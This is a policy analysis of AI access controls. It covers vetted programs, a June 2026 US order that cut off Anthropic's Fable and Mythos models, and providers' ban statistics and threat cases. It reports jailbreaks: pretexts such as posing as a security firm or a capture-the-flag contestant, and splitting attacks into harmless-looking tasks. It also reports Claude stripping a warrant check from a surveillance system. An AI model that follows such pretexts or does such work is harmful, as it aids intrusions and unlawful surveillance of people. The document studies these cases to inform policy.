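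Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A skilled criminal group could presumably already attack a company like this, but the worry is that the model might let someone with little skill do it for $50.

This changes how much harm a wrongly approved user can do. Suppose OpenAI approved 5,000 people for reduced refusals and one in a thousand meant harm. Those five could do far more damage with a model that can take over a company's network within hours than with one that writes slightly better phishing emails, even if the vetting was equally accurate. As a model becomes more dangerous, a provider has to admit fewer people or check them better to keep the expected harm the same. OpenAI has done both by limiting GPT-6.2 Astra's reduced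 refusals to approved organizations.

This result has important limits because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Neither customers with standard safeguards nor Red customers, who still face some refusals and monitoring, get the model in that form. But Red is closer than the public version to what the institute tested, so the result is better evidence about the risk of admitting the wrong person to Red than about the risk of open sign-up.

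Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was somewhat more reassuring. It found that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The model was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%. That suggests an organization with good defenses and people watching the network would fare better than the simulated company did, though many hospitals and small businesses have neither.

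The same test can also support looser access. If a model can find the holes in a network in five hours, the people who run that network should want to use it before an attacker does. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their resilience. When OpenAI launched the program in February, it argued that other companies would soon offer many cyber-capable models, including some that anybody could download. If attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, strict access limits mostly hold back defenders.

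The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the other models are. The institute's published Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether a freely available model could do the same. If none can, limiting GPT-6.2 Astra's reduced refusals to Red gives defenders a real head start, and a few months could be enough to fix a lot of software. Once a comparable model is free to download, refusing an honest freelancer will protect far fewer people, and OpenAI would have a good reason to extend the reduced refusals to Blue.

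## The June 2026 US order against Anthropic's models and the approved-customer lists

OpenAI and Anthropic set up their vetted-access programs voluntarily, but in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the government approved a list of customers who could use them again, and it kept using such lists after the order ended.

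### Two models, two defaults

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with its strongest safeguards to date. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. A customer whose purpose was unknown could start using Fable that day but could not use Mythos.

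Anthropic at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). To sell a public version, Fable, it relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests. When Fable's safeguards blocked a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

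Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A programmer with an innocent question about a bug might therefore get the weaker model's answer. A jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) matters less if it works only on requests within this margin, because Anthropic thought those were probably harmless.

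Anthropic says that US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its public release. A person close to the company said the government had approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A week before the launch, President Trump had told agencies by executive order to design a voluntary system for vetting new models, but that system did not exist yet.

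### From the order to its withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day and left its other models running.

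On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos. The exemption covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30, Lutnick wrote in a letter that a license was "no longer required" for either Mythos or Fable (quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable returned the next day.

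| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved US companies and agencies |
| From July 1 | The general public | Approved US organizations, with more partners to follow |

For four days, customers could use the more dangerous model but not the safer one. This makes little sense as a ranking of risk, but the government could read through a list of 100 organizations and could not do the same for Fable's users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to Anthropic.

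### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that it did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic decided to suspend everyone else as well, explaining that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

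This is the company's own explanation, but it is plausible. Ordinary sign-up does not show a customer's citizenship. An IP address gives a rough location, which might have been enough if the order had covered only people abroad, but it also covered foreign citizens in the United States, such as a French engineer in Boston. Many people also use Claude through an employer's account or a third-party app, where Anthropic may not know who they are.

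Even a passport would not always have shown whether a customer could keep access. The export rules define a foreign national as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. An Indian citizen with a US green card should therefore have kept access, but Anthropic would have needed immigration papers to know that. Business customers would have had similar trouble. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users.

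With no time to prepare and a threat of prosecution, Anthropic could be sure of complying with the law only by refusing everyone. It could perhaps have kept a few customers, such as a federal agency that employs only citizens, and the June 26 list shows that such an arrangement was possible. But that list took two weeks to negotiate, and it also exempted the partners' foreign employees, so nobody had to separate a company's staff by citizenship.

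A provider can apply a rule person by person only if it can check the fact the rule depends on. Nationality is far easier to check than purpose because governments document it, but Anthropic still could not check it in time. Nationality was also a poor substitute for purpose, since a nationality check would have cleared an American who planned to sell software flaws to a foreign spy agency and blocked a Canadian who writes software for lawyers.

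### The dispute over the risk

Lutnick wrote in his letter that the government issued the order because of the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The order came after officials learned that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them.

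Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company called the finding narrow and said the flaws were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without a jailbreak.

Anthropic later tested this claim more thoroughly and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model, so withholding Fable would not have denied the officer this help.

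Anthropic had an interest in this result, but many outsiders agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

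The government still had some reason to worry. Anthropic itself said Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts. Fable was the same model with safeguards, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a broad way past them eventually. An official who had just heard about one gap in the safeguards, three days after launch, might reasonably have feared there were others. If the government had waited for proof of a serious jailbreak, a foreign agency might have used one first.

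However, this argument applies to every strong model with safeguards, since all safeguards have some weaknesses. It would have supported the same order on launch day, when the government reportedly approved the release. The government's new information by June 12 was the Amazon finding, which seems to have added very little to the risk officials already knew about. Anthropic has the stronger argument here, although it can't promise that the next jailbreak will be as mild.

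The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic drafted the scale afterwards, so it is unsurprising that the scale makes its own case look minor. If everyone had accepted a threshold beforehand, the government could have cited it to support the order, and Anthropic could have disputed whether the finding met it.

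The shutdown produced little evidence about misuse, because with every customer locked out, there was no new traffic to check for foreign agents. The useful evidence came from trying the same tasks on other models. Anthropic could have done this with Fable still running, and had made a first comparison before it announced the shutdown.

During those weeks, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable was therefore slightly less useful to legitimate users when it returned, because of a fix for a gap that, according to Anthropic, had exposed only routine defensive work.

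### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for something. BIS doesn't have to write a general rule first, so the order could arrive on a Friday evening without warning.

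The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

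The regulation matches the fear that Lutnick described, and Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave BIS some factual basis for that fear. But the order went far beyond the countries the regulation covers and applied to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

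A deeper problem is that Anthropic may not be exporting anything when it answers a prompt. The model stays in a data center, and the customer only sends and receives text. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that giving foreigners remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, as long as they do not receive the software's code or the underlying technology. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter.

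Commerce relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to an Iranian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to Iran. But the company must actually release the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count. A Fable user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an ordinary exchange with the model as a release.

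Commerce's best reply would probably be that distillation, or training another model on Fable's answers, could transfer some of Fable's ability abroad. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. Engineers can sometimes recover the readable source code from it, yet the deemed-export rules exclude object code. The comparison seems fair for someone who asks Fable a few questions a day. It is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of prompts to copy the model, but Lutnick's order treated both users alike.

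The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, which Harvard Law Review also discusses, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information someone needed to build a controlled item. The user plainly receives the answer, so there would be no question about whether the technology was released. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. The theory would better support a narrower rule that let Anthropic keep answering a foreign lawyer's questions about contracts.

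The legal case for the order was strongest for the small group of Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. They have access to the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review accepts that this is probably a release. Anthropic had already hired these people and could identify them. The case was weakest for the hundreds of millions of users who lost Fable.

### The bill and the lawsuit

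Congress has been considering a law on remote access since before the order. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items and require licenses for it. Its supporters mainly want to stop foreign adversaries from using the cloud to rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy.

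The Senate has been slower. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). It was still pending on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate does not seem to have voted on it since.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power in June, because Congress would not need to grant a power that already existed. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to clear up a doubt. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, states only that the current law "does not explicitly address" remote access.

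Passing the bill might not settle the matter either, because Commerce would still have to show that a model is a controlled item. The think tank IAPS also argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. That criticism concerns rented computing power, and a definition written for rented chips might not cover a model's answers.

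A court could have reviewed the order sooner. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for attorneys, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Even if Anthropic had managed to block only foreigners, the company would have lost access for those developers.

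Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", which the law on economic sanctions protects. Anthropic did not join the suit.

Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling seems to have followed. Legion had regained access to its model, so a judge would probably have seen little left to decide. Legion could have argued that the government might do the same thing again, but it now had less reason to keep litigating.

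### What the shutdown cost

Neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have published an estimate of the losses. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but plaintiffs commonly describe harm this way. Fable had been on sale for three days when Anthropic switched it off, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. Its competitors had lost Fable too. Companies that had quickly rebuilt their products around Fable may still have been badly hurt, but no public figures show how many were.

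Most users probably lost only Fable's advantage over the next best model for about two and a half weeks. That is a small loss per person, but it affected a great many people. Suppose Fable had 200 million users, and 200 of them worked for hostile intelligence agencies. The shutdown would then have cut off about a million legitimate users for each dangerous one. It could still have been worth doing if one of the 200 had been about to use Fable to shut down a power grid, but the Amazon finding gave little reason to expect that.

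The order cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web. An order meant to reduce a security risk thus interrupted a close ally's work to measure that risk. The US government could easily have exempted such institutes, because it already knew who they were.

The order also gave customers a new reason to worry about depending on a single provider. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, and Bove noted that the possibility of the government switching off its models could hurt those plans. A hospital or bank might consider the same risk when choosing a model and keep a second one ready, which costs money even if the government never issues another order.

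The shutdown did show that default deny can work quickly, because both models were unavailable worldwide within hours, faster than any provider could have reviewed its customers. Restoring access took 18 days of meetings, tests and new safeguards. If officials learn of a serious jailbreak that criminals are already using, they will want that speed. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

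To end the dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, describes these promises as conditions of Fable's return. They deal mostly with testing models and safeguards, and would not help Anthropic learn whether a particular customer is foreign or dangerous.

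### The approved-customer lists

On June 26, the day approved partners regained access to Mythos, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model so far. About 20 customers could use it. The government had asked OpenAI to start with a small group, and OpenAI told the government who the customers were.

Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving the government's feedback. OpenAI planned to expand the list the following week. It stressed that its cooperation was voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, and that Sol had not reached the level of cyber risk that OpenAI calls "Critical". But Fable was offline that day under an order from the same government, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that a refusal would not go well.

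OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". It called the limited release a short-term step toward wider access within weeks. The step was temporary for Sol, and ordinary customers can now use the model with standard safeguards.

Government approval then spread to the companies' programs for vetted customers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July 17 CNBC report that the administration was deciding who could join both Glasswing and Daybreak. Until then, the companies had made those decisions themselves. Constantin connects the change to a government program called Gold Eagle.

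The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. Both accounts may be partly true. No published law required Anthropic or OpenAI to submit names, but after June both companies knew that Commerce was willing to send a letter before resolving whether it was legal. On June 30, Anthropic said it was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos, although it no longer needed a license.

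A government list of approved customers could be better than a provider's for checking identity and ownership. Intelligence agencies may know that a plausible-looking security firm is a front for a foreign spy service, which neither OpenAI nor an identity-checking company could learn from the firm's registration papers. Officials also know which companies run power grids and water systems, and those companies most urgently need to find flaws in their own systems.

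It does not make end use much easier to confirm. Anthropic and OpenAI have the logs, so they are still better able to notice misuse after access begins.

The greater weakness is that outsiders cannot tell how the government chooses companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding "company by company", without a law or oversight. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime. OpenAI's criteria for Daybreak are vague in places, but applicants can at least read them. A company left off the government's list may not know whether it failed a security check, applied too late or displeased someone.

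The government's quarrel with Anthropic makes this concern more serious. Earlier in 2026, the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. There is no public proof that the June order was a punishment. But without published criteria, Anthropic's customers cannot rule that out, and a company in a dispute with the administration might reasonably wonder whether it would be approved.

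### The position in late 2026

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were keen to join the "trusted partner" program, which lets them use the most advanced models before the public, but that it was unclear to people outside the administration how the program worked. In June, Trump had also ordered a voluntary system for testing new models. The White House finalized it in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News (2026). It is unclear whether officials still review the names of new partners.

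Anthropic has kept the split it introduced in June for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. So it still allows access to its strongest public model by default despite the order, although it now shares more of its testing with the government.

BIS did issue a general rule on remote access on November 16, but it concerns computing power. It requires a license to export advanced chips when a company knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule takes effect once the Federal Register publishes it, and it gives some companies 90 days to comply with parts of it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

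The legal question from June is still open. The new rule addresses when a data center may have a problem renting computing power to a Chinese company, but it does not make clear whether Anthropic's answering a Canadian's prompt is an export. Commerce could still send another provider the same kind of letter, and that provider would have only hours to choose between cutting off its customers and risking prosecution.

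## Open sign-up and later bans: what enforcement reports show

Most customers never apply to a vetted program or appear on a government list. They open an account, start sending requests, and hear from the provider only if something looks wrong. Allowing access by default therefore depends on the provider catching misuse early and keeping those users from quickly returning. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have described some of the people they caught.

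### From a suspicious request to a ban

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), required by the EU's law on online platforms, describes how the company finds misuse. Automated classifiers scan conversations for signs of it, investigators look more closely at accounts that seem suspicious, and users can report problems.

Some investigations start with information from outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Most of what the operation's account produced looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In another case, OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender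 on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to an account writing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. In a third case, OpenAI started with some AI-written social media posts and uncovered a much larger Russian campaign built around a supposed Israeli think tank (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

A classifier can also block a request and leave the account open. In May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher in an unsupported country had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu experiments. Its biology classifiers had kept this work off the stronger models, so the researcher was using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks Claude's help was mostly clerical. The classifiers had limited the damage for weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew who the user was.

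A ban from Anthropic does not imply that the user had a bad purpose. The reasons it lists for bans include repeated violations of its usage policy, but also creating an account from an unsupported location and being under 18, so a 16-year-old who uses Claude for chemistry homework can lose an account. Anthropic says banned users can log in and fill out an appeal form, and those on consumer plans can still export their data or delete the account.

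### ID checks for accounts under suspicion

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking users for ID in what it called a "small number of cases" (Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The September report gives more specific triggers, such as signs that an account is reselling Claude without permission or operating from China, Russia or Iran.

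Anthropic's procedure resembles OpenAI's, with Persona again checking a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Users get several attempts, and anyone who still fails can ask Anthropic to review the case, whereas OpenAI's staff cannot override the result of an organization verification.

A customer who fails OpenAI's check keeps their existing access, while Anthropic bans accounts that fail a check triggered by signs of abuse. Even if an account passes, Anthropic may still ban it for one of the usual reasons.

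Anthropic therefore allows access by default and comes close to denying it by default once it suspects an account. This spares most honest customers from showing ID, but the check reaches only people who already look suspicious. Careful attackers work hard to avoid suspicion, and those who succeed are never asked for ID. The check can also fall on honest customers, such as an accountant who routes their traffic through the wrong country for privacy and may then have to show ID or lose the account.

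Criminals have also found ways around identity checks elsewhere. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking actor who sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed their input to a real service. The victim completed a genuine check, and the actor took over the verified session. A live selfie would not stop this, because the victim's face is real and matches the document.

### How many accounts Anthropic bans

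Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures every six months on its Transparency Hub. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last two columns below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
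|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In late 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. That is about 3.3% of appeals and about 0.12% of all 1.45 million bans, but neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans.

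The 3.3% covers only people who appealed, who aren't typical of banned users. A student who loses a free account may just switch to ChatGPT. Someone with 500 fake accounts may appeal none of the bans, or may use a script to appeal them all. Anthropic also reviews its own decisions, so it may reject some appeals from people who did nothing wrong. It may also restore some correctly banned accounts out of leniency.

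A bigger problem with the 0.12% figure is that it leaves out mistaken bans that nobody appealed. About 1.4 million bans, or 96% of the total, went unappealed in late 2025. If one in a hundred of those was a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned another 14,000 accounts, about eight times as many as it restored. Throwaway accounts also lower the percentage. If nine in ten of the banned accounts were throwaways, the 1,700 overturned bans would be about 1.2% of the rest.

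In early 2026, bans rose almost eightfold, to about 63,000 a day. Appeals rose at nearly the same rate, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold, so appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic does not explain why. A new detection system may have caught many innocent people, which would mean the policy got worse for legitimate customers. Alternatively, reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or the new ID checks may have given honest users a way to prove who they were. Either of these would mean the policy got better for legitimate customers.

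In six months, customers lost 42,000 accounts that Anthropic later decided they should have kept. This count is a better measure of the harm than either percentage, although it is probably too low.

Anthropic also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge its bans. It does not break them down by reason or country, or separate API accounts from consumer accounts, even though banning one company's API account may cut off thousands of people who use that company's app. It is also unclear whether each period counts the same things. In its figures for early 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and regional rules.

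Few bans seem to involve serious attacks. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It may have banned others for the same reason, but even ten times that number would be less than 1% of all the accounts it banned in the second half of 2025 alone. Most banned users presumably lost their accounts for something else, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of them meant any harm.

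### Eight cases

The companies' threat reports give much more detail about individual users. The cases are a poor sample, since Anthropic chose its September cases for being notable and new and says they "aren't typical misuse". But the reports are still the best public record of what people did with open access before they were stopped.

The best-known case is from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group tried to break into about 30 targets and succeeded with a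 handful before Anthropic noticed its sustained activity. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

Google described a simpler version of the same trick, in which a user asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that an attacker had already compromised. Gemini refused. The user then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, where people practice hacking on machines set up for the purpose. Gemini gave useful help, and the user repeated the excuse for several weeks. Google saw other attackers pose as students or security researchers.

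Two of Anthropic's 2026 cases involved weapons. In one, a user in China posed as a US defense manufacturer while using Claude to design a system to intercept torpedoes, apparently for the Chinese navy. In the other, a small team of Russian freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets. They had opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start the drone project until mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

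In a milder example from OpenAI, people in China used ChatGPT to write comments blaming American data centers for higher electricity bills, and posted them as if they were ordinary Americans. They also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which described how to build believable fake accounts and keep them from being shut down (OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026)).

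A French-speaking hacker with political motives needed no account to target European political parties, news organizations and think tanks for a month. They searched for API keys that companies had carelessly exposed and rotated through them, which mixed their requests with those of the legitimate owners.

One Anthropic investigation began when the company's biology classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The application described the research as civilian, but the work was to be done at a military institute. Investigators traced the application to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used zero data retention to hide what the scientists were asking. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists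 intended harm.

A consultant probably based in Mali's capital used an ordinary Claude subscription to build a phone surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that compiled a file on any phone number.

| Case | What the user claimed | What exposed them | What happened first |
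|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | To be testing defenses for a security firm | Sustained activity | A handful of break-ins |
| Hacking contest (Google) | To be a contestant | Unclear | Help with an attack, then weeks of further misuse |
| Torpedo defense (Anthropic) | To be a US defense manufacturer | Anthropic's search for weapons work | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the control software |
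| Drone swarm (Anthropic) | No claim reported | Anthropic's search for weapons work | Software tested in simulation and partly loaded onto real hardware |
| Data center comments (OpenAI) | To be ordinary Americans, in the posts | Their own work reports revealed their methods | Posts that few people noticed |
| Stolen keys (Anthropic) | Nothing, since the requests seemed to come from the keys' owners | Anthropic does not say | Access to at least 14 organizations |
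| Virus research platform (Anthropic) | To be doing civilian research | A blocked request that involved a military institute | Covert access for dozens of researchers |
| Malian surveillance (Anthropic) | No claim reported | Anthropic does not say | A working national surveillance system |

### Which checks might have stopped them

The verdicts in the next table are judgments, because nobody has tested how these cases would have gone under different rules. A determined group that failed one check might well have found a way past it.

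| Case | ID check | Stated purpose | Country block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Perhaps, though a state can supply false papers | No, the group gave a false one | Already in place |
| Hacking contest | Unclear | No, the user gave a false one | Unclear |
| Torpedo defense | Probably, with a business check | Perhaps, since Anthropic forbids weapons design | Already in place |
| Drone swarm | Probably | No, the project came later | Already in place |
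| Data center comments | Probably | No, they could have claimed to be in marketing | Already in place |
| Stolen keys | No | No | No |
| Virus research platform | Perhaps, for the operator but not for the researchers | Perhaps, if it had mentioned the military institute | Already in place |
| Malian surveillance | No | Perhaps, if the consultant had been honest | Only by shutting out all of Mali |

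In five of the eight cases, the provider already refused service to the country involved, but the groups got in anyway, often by using a VPN or renting a server elsewhere. These groups were exactly the kind of user that country blocks are meant to keep out. The blocks probably do turn away less determined users, who never appear in threat reports.

An ID check would have been harder to get around, since renting a foreign server is much easier than getting a foreign passport that matches the user's face. But it would have worked mainly by enforcing the country rule. A Russian driver's license would have shown Anthropic that the drone builders were Russian, but not that they were building drones. The same team would have passed if they had lived in Portugal and held Portuguese papers.

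A limit of one account per ID, like OpenAI's, would also have hampered an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for rural voters. It would likewise hamper companies that copy Claude through thousands of false accounts.

ID checks are much less useful against people who don't need to hide their identity. The Malian consultant presumably had valid papers, as did LKM Company, a French advertising agency. According to Anthropic, LKM used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, slanted to suit paying clients. A real agency in a supported country would pass identity and business checks, and could truthfully say that it wrote online content for clients.

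No sign-up check would have prevented the use of the stolen keys, because their owners were legitimate customers who would have passed. Google also warned in September that attackers were stealing access to paid AI services (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Stricter sign-up would presumably make stolen keys more valuable to criminals who could no longer get access by registering. A provider that tightens its sign-up should therefore also help customers protect their keys, for instance by accepting requests only from approved addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber.

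Asking customers for their purpose would have helped least. The espionage group and Google's supposed contestant both gave one, and their lies got them help. The drone builders could have truthfully written "freelance programming" for nearly all their accounts. By contrast, an honest answer from the Malian consultant might have been easy to confirm, because the intelligence service could have vouched for the project. Anthropic would then have known the end use and still had to decide whether to refuse a government that was spying on its own citizens without warrants.

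Confirming authorization would have been more effective against the espionage group than asking for a purpose. The group said it was testing its targets' defenses, and a phone call to any of the 30 organizations could have shown this was false. A provider cannot make such calls for every customer who mentions security testing, but it could require the owner's confirmation before a model attacks a live system, which would affect far fewer people.

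Companies can check for some warning signs without asking honest customers for identification. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Comparing new sign-ups with lists of known attackers' addresses will catch only careless people.

### What a ban leaves behind

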